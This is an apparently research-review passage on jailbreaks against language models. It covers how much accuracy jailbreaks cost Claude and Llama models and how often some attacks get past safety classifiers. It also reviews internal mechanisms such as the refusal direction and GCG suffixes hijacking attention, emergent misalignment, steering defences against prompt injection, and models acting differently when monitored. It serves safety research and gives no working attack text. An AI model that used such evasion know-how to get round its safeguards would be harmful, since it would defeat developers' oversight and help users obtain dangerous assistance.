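In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. All four researchers work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, and the others use methods such as role play, planted instructions and optimised text. Many of the 28 came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards, whereas Nikolić and colleagues used published attacks.

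Zhu and colleagues tested models on questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. They did not train the models to refuse these questions. They compared each model's accuracy on the plain questions with its accuracy when a jailbreak surrounded or encoded them. In both conditions, they tried ten ways of asking, such as requesting detailed reasoning, and kept the best score. They counted missing answers as wrong.

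The table shows the average share of accuracy lost across the jailbreaks, calculated from the published scores. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and CloningScenarios of long questions about laboratory procedures. *Thinking* means the model reasoned at its maximum effort setting before answering.

| Model | WMDP biology | GPQA Diamond | CloningScenarios | Average of all five benchmarks |
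|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 39% | 31% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 27% | 30% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 18% | 17% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, thinking | 2% | 6% | 25% | 8% |

The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with thinking. CloningScenarios is the main exception. Thinking raised Opus 4.6's score there from 75.8% to 97.0% without a jailbreak, but its average jailbroken score rose only from 62.7% to 73.2%. The relative loss therefore grew even though the jailbroken model gave more correct answers. An attacker would care more about the jailbroken score of 73.2%, which is higher than the 66.7% that Sonnet 4.5 scored without a jailbreak.

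The result for CloningScenarios is also imprecise. The scores on the plain questions are all multiples of 1/33, so the benchmark probably has 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points. With so few questions, keeping the best of ten scores inflates the result by chance, both with and without a jailbreak. On the other four benchmarks, Opus 4.6 with thinking lost an average of only 3.5%.

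### Where the damage comes from

Much of the accuracy loss on weaker models came from failing to decode the question. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that success at decoding a cipher correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Role play and planted instructions lowered accuracy considerably for Haiku 4.5 but generally by less than 10% for the more capable models.

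Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69), and this held separately for jailbreaks with and without ciphers. The prompt's perplexity did not correlate significantly with the loss in accuracy, so how strange a prompt looks is a poor guide to how much it will damage the answer. Adding the same number of irrelevant tokens to a plain question would show whether length alone causes some of the loss.

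Performance also tended to fall more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across the models, it fell by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helped most, and 12.0% on WMDP, where it hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern only suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that differ in other ways.

### Why larger Llama models did not lose less

The two studies reached different conclusions about the effect of model capability. Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model as on the smaller ones, and concluded that greater capability does not reduce it.

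Differences in the models' ability may explain part of the disagreement. On WMDP biology, the unrestricted Llama models scored from 69.5% to 82.8%, while the Claude models scored from 82.2% to 89.9% without a jailbreak, so the strongest Llama model was only about as good as the weakest Claude model. The jailbreak tax may start to fall only above the level the Llama models reached, though the comparison is rough because the two teams asked the questions differently.

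The studies also tested different attacks. A more capable model can decode a harder cipher, but it can't recover a number that another model deleted while rewriting the prompt. PAIR and TAP, which reduced accuracy on GSM8K the most, were not among the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study, so they might still reduce accuracy on Opus 4.6.

The formulas could also produce different trends from the same replies. If a weak model can't decode a question and gives no answer, Zhu and colleagues count that as an error, while the formula in *The Jailbreak Tax* leaves the question out. As models get better at decoding, Zhu and colleagues' measure improves, but the other may not change.

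### Damage measured apart from success

Because the Claude models answered the benchmark questions even without a jailbreak, a jailbreak that had no effect on a model would show no loss of accuracy. GCG suffixes, for example, barely reduced accuracy on any of the models. Claude may stay competent when such a suffix jailbreaks it, or it may simply ignore the suffix. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured accuracy loss separately from jailbreak success, and that most of their jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current safeguards. The average loss over all 28 jailbreaks may therefore differ from the average for those that work.

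They used 25 harmful biology requests and three Claude models to measure how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous exchanges. Some complex ciphers got past the classifiers 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets past a classifier, succeeded 92–100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. In a test on Sonnet 4.5, stronger optimisation against the classifier did not reduce accuracy further.

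However, avoiding the classifier is a loose definition of success, because the classifier would have no reason to block an exchange in which Claude refused the request or replied with gibberish. The measurements show that a jailbreak can get past the classifier while barely harming answers to harmless questions, but not how many of the 25 harmful requests received a competent answer.

Harmless questions are also an imperfect substitute for harmful ones. A jailbroken model might solve a biology question normally but give vague answers to dangerous requests, and a multiple-choice test would not reveal this. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to models without safety training, so that researchers can measure how much jailbreaks reduce performance on harmful tasks whose results can be checked, such as some in cybersecurity.

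Another option is to check directly whether the jailbroken answers are correct. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a judge that does this, and reports that requiring correct answers substantially changes how robust models appear. Counting wrong answers as failed jailbreaks can understate the risk when even a wrong answer breaks the developer's policy. Without an unrestricted model for comparison, the judge also can't show whether the jailbreak caused a mistake.

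### Carrying a discount to another model

Jailbreaking reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 39%. The same proportional loss would have left Opus 4.6 with thinking at about 56%, but it averaged 87.3% when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues advise developers writing a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, not to lower their risk estimates on the assumption that jailbreaks damage answers, unless they have tested the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

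That advice applies even if the trend doesn't hold everywhere, because the jailbreak tax on a single Llama model ranged from almost nothing to 91% depending on the attack. A figure measured on the right model could therefore still be badly wrong for a different jailbreak.

The trend needs testing on models from other developers because Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude. They expect it to hold elsewhere and call for replications. The nearest evidence from another model family involves changes to model weights instead of prompts. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that three of four OpenAI models kept similar general-knowledge scores after fine-tuning removed their safeguards.

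Jailbreaks that slightly reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions may reduce it more on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, which worked as an agent that searched the web and delegated work to other agents. Its average score fell by 40% from 58.6% without a jailbreak, compared with losses of 8–15% on the question-and-answer benchmarks. The researchers consider this result preliminary because the agent often failed to keep using the cipher and because they tried only one of many ways to adapt the jailbreaks to agents. A more skilled attacker might find a way that reduces accuracy less.

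## Measurements inside the model

Output tests can show that an optimised suffix works better than a random one, but not how. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can also measure its internal activity. If an optimised edit works through a specific pathway that random edits don't affect, and blocking that pathway stops the attack, general disruption becomes a less likely explanation.

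As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *direction* in activation space is a pattern of change across this list, with some numbers rising and others falling. Researchers often find a direction by averaging the activations separately for two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting one average from the other. In an *intervention*, they change the activations while the model runs to see whether the output changes. Adding or subtracting a direction is called *activation steering*. It differs from steering by a prompt edit because it changes the activations directly rather than through the prompt.

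### The refusal direction

In a small experiment, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compares an optimised suffix with a control, a random suffix of the same length. The researchers ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions with each type of suffix and with none, and measured how similar the activations at the last token were to a direction associated with refusal. The similarity was high without a suffix and stayed high with a random one, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimised one.

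The experiment used a new random suffix for each instruction, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual draw. But it tested only one optimised suffix. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several and finds that the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced similarity to the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely did. Shifts perpendicular to that direction were also associated with success on new requests, so a good suffix probably does more than suppress the refusal direction.

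As with keyword matching, a shift away from refusal doesn't show that the reply is useful.

### Suffixes that dominate the model's attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used GCG to optimise 1,200 suffixes on the small model Gemma2-2B, each for a single harmful request, and then tried them on 741 requests. StrongREJECT's small trained judge scored the replies, and a score of at least 0.65 counted as a success. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of requests on which a suffix succeeds its *universality*. Most suffixes had a universality above 2%, and the strongest reached 20–60%.

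Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how adversarial suffixes act through *attention*, the mechanism that lets the activations of one token draw on those of earlier tokens. Chat software places a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these markers, nearly all of 1,000 previously successful jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped the jailbreaks only occasionally.

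The suffix also did more than produce an agreeable opening. When the researchers supplied that opening themselves, blocking the route to the markers still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

They then tried the reverse, using 300 pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same request. Some of the failures had random suffixes. Copying the attention output at the markers from the successful attempt into the failed one produced a jailbreak in most cases. But this output combines information from the request and the suffix, so the test doesn't isolate what the suffix contributed.

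To measure that contribution, let *a* be the total attention output at the last marker in one layer, and *s* the part that comes from the suffix. Then

dominance = (s · a) / |a|²

The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. If *a* is (10, 0) and *s* is (8, 3), the suffix has a dominance of 0.8. Its sideways component, 3, doesn't affect the score because the other tokens cancel it.

On 30 harmful requests, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared 100 GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text: random characters or words, irrelevant sentences, formatting instructions, demands for a harmless opening, and a handcrafted jailbreak demanding an agreeable opening. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, dominance was more than 1.5 times as high for the GCG suffixes as for the other texts. The request itself contributed much less than usual.

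This difference is good evidence that GCG suffixes affect the model in a way that random text does not. It is weaker evidence of steering, because dominance measures how much the suffix contributes, not whether that contribution makes the target output more likely. A suffix optimised for a harmless output might dominate the markers just as strongly, so this test also needs a control suffix with a different target.

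A handcrafted jailbreak can steer a model toward a harmful answer without the extreme dominance of a GCG suffix, so low dominance isn't evidence against steering either.

### Dominance and success

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared universality with average dominance for 350 of the suffixes. The rank correlation was highest in the later-middle layers and reached 0.55 in layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). Dominance therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks (0.55 squared). The researchers chose the layer using ten requests and found similar correlations on 20 others, so the result is unlikely to come from picking the best layer.

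A repeat of the analysis used only attempts that ended in refusal, because a successful jailbreak might itself change the activations. More universal suffixes still had higher dominance. Since the model refused every time, internal measurements can detect differences between suffixes that a success rate on the same attempts would miss. A large internal shift also need not change the reply.

They also measured dominance along a direction that separates successful GCG attempts from failed ones, and found a similar correlation. This comes closer to measuring movement toward the target, although the direction depends on which attempts the judge labels successful.

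Ben-Tov and colleagues also weakened the pathway to see whether attacks would fail. They ranked the contributions that attention carries from the user's message to the markers by attention score, and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The table shows attack success on about 1,500 GCG prompts per model and accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
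|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The near-identical starting rates suggest that the researchers selected prompts to give a 60% success rate, and that these rates are not typical of GCG. The falls are still large, and the small changes in MMLU accuracy make it unlikely that the intervention simply broke the models. Weakening a random 1% of the contributions would be a useful further control. If the attacks still worked, the choice of contributions must matter.

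### Random tokens can have large effects too

Internal evidence for steering is strongest when random edits don't change the relevant activations, but sometimes they do. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave on many subjects after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They added 200 random strings of one or a few tokens to the end of eight questions. The models gave 30 replies to each version, and a language model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for how harmful or malicious it was.

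The average rating for a question varied with the added tokens, with a mean spread of 52 to 74 points across four models. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest of the 200 averages, part of it is sampling noise. In the extreme case where half the replies score 0 and half score 100, an average of 30 replies has a standard error of about nine points. The highest and lowest of 200 such averages would then differ by about 50 points even if the tokens had no effect. Rating 200 batches of replies to the unedited question would show how much of the spread is noise.

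Li and colleagues then tested whether activations could predict which additions made the replies worse. One predictor was the distance between a prompt's activations and the average for the harmful training data. This distance had predicted reply quality well across prompts on different subjects, with prompts nearer the training data drawing worse replies (average rank correlation of −0.73). Another predictor was a "misalignment direction" from earlier research.

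They also fitted a new direction by regression, using the model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning to predict how badly it would behave afterwards on 822 ordinary chat prompts. They then applied this direction to the eight edited questions. The table gives rank correlations with the harmfulness ratings for random additions and for paraphrases. A useful distance measure would have a strongly negative correlation, and a useful direction a strongly positive one.

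| Model and edit | Distance | Existing direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, paraphrases | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, paraphrases | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, paraphrases | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

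Only the fitted direction predicted the ratings consistently, so some of the spread probably came from real effects of the random tokens. But these correlations overstate how well the direction would predict the effect of a single edit. Li and colleagues grouped the edits into 20 bins and correlated the bin averages, which removes much of the noise. The method also uses activations averaged over the tokens of a reply, so it can't predict behaviour from the prompt alone.

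These models were already prone to misbehave, and a few random tokens may have much less effect on an ordinary safety-trained model. Still, even an unoptimised edit can move activations in a direction that predicts misbehaviour. A shift in that direction after an attack is therefore evidence of steering only if it is larger than random edits usually produce.

### Random directions as controls

Interventions need controls for the same reason that prompt edits do. A large change to the activations in any direction may disrupt a model. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) presents a defence against prompt injection that subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of every token in a tool's output. The direction comes from comparing cases where the model followed a planted instruction with cases where it did not.

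As a control, Russinovich replaced the fitted direction with random directions of the same size. On the data used for fitting, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 47.7% depending on the direction. A researcher who tested only one random direction could have concluded either that any disturbance stops the attacks or that many attacks survive a random disturbance.

On a separate set of 141 cases, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a matched control. The fitted result was 4.7 standard deviations below the average of six random draws. An exact permutation test, which Russinovich describes as using seven draws, gave p = 0.125. This is the lowest value possible with seven random directions (1/8), so it isn't evidence that the fitted direction made no difference.

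A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making the model do nothing. With the control direction in this comparison, the model failed to act more often than it did without an attack. The fitted direction made such failures less common, so its advantage didn't come from stopping the model from acting.

Damage to ordinary tasks was less specific to the fitted direction. In an earlier test on AgentDojo, two random directions reduced success on harmless tasks by 21.8 and 27.3 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the fitted direction. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the results suggest that much of the damage comes from the size of the change rather than its direction.

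As a further check for general damage, Russinovich reversed the intervention, adding the direction instead of subtracting it. This raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from about 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. Random directions did not raise it in any of his controls. General damage would tend to lower the success rate whether he added or subtracted the direction.

Random directions may still be too weak a control, just as random tokens are for a fluent prompt edit. *PRISM* (2026) examines claims that models behave differently when their prompts suggest that someone is monitoring them. Adding a direction meant to capture this behaviour raised a Llama model's compliance with requests by 7.4 percentage points per unit of strength. A control direction learned only from refusals raised it by 11.3 points, so the first result doesn't show that the effect was specific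 to the intended direction.

Activation steering can change how often jailbreaks succeed even when its purpose is unrelated to safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering Qwen 14B toward "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. A change in compliance after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism an attack uses.

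### Correlates and causes

A direction in a model's activations can distinguish successful attacks from failed ones without causing the difference. Russinovich found one that cleanly separated the two on new attacks, but steering with it left the attack success rate almost unchanged, at 29.9% compared with 30.3% without steering. He concludes that the direction reflected the outcome of the model's decision. It might still be useful for detecting attacks.

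The results also depend on where researchers measure activations. Some injections don't change which tool the agent chooses, only a detail such as the address on an email. Russinovich tried to predict from the activations whether the model would adopt the attacker's detail. Predictions from activations at the planted text were close to chance, with an *AUC* of 0.527 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while those from the point where the model wrote the detail had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.90. But steering the activations during writing made no detectable difference to the number of successful attacks, which was four out of 65 with steering and five without it.

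A failed intervention is informative only if the method can change behaviour. *PRISM* checks this by removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, which raised compliance with harmful requests by about 31 percentage points. The robot experiments included a comparison with randomly chosen neurons, which checks whether a successful intervention's effect is specific to the neurons selected.

The internal evidence on optimised suffixes comes mainly from open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the detailed attention analysis used only Gemma2-2B. Russinovich tested models with up to about 106 billion parameters, but he was studying prompt injection and a defence. Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models because the tests require access to the activations. A developer could repeat the simplest experiment on its own model by comparing activations for unedited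 requests, random suffixes and optimised suffixes. It could then check whether the optimised suffixes also produce more useful answers.
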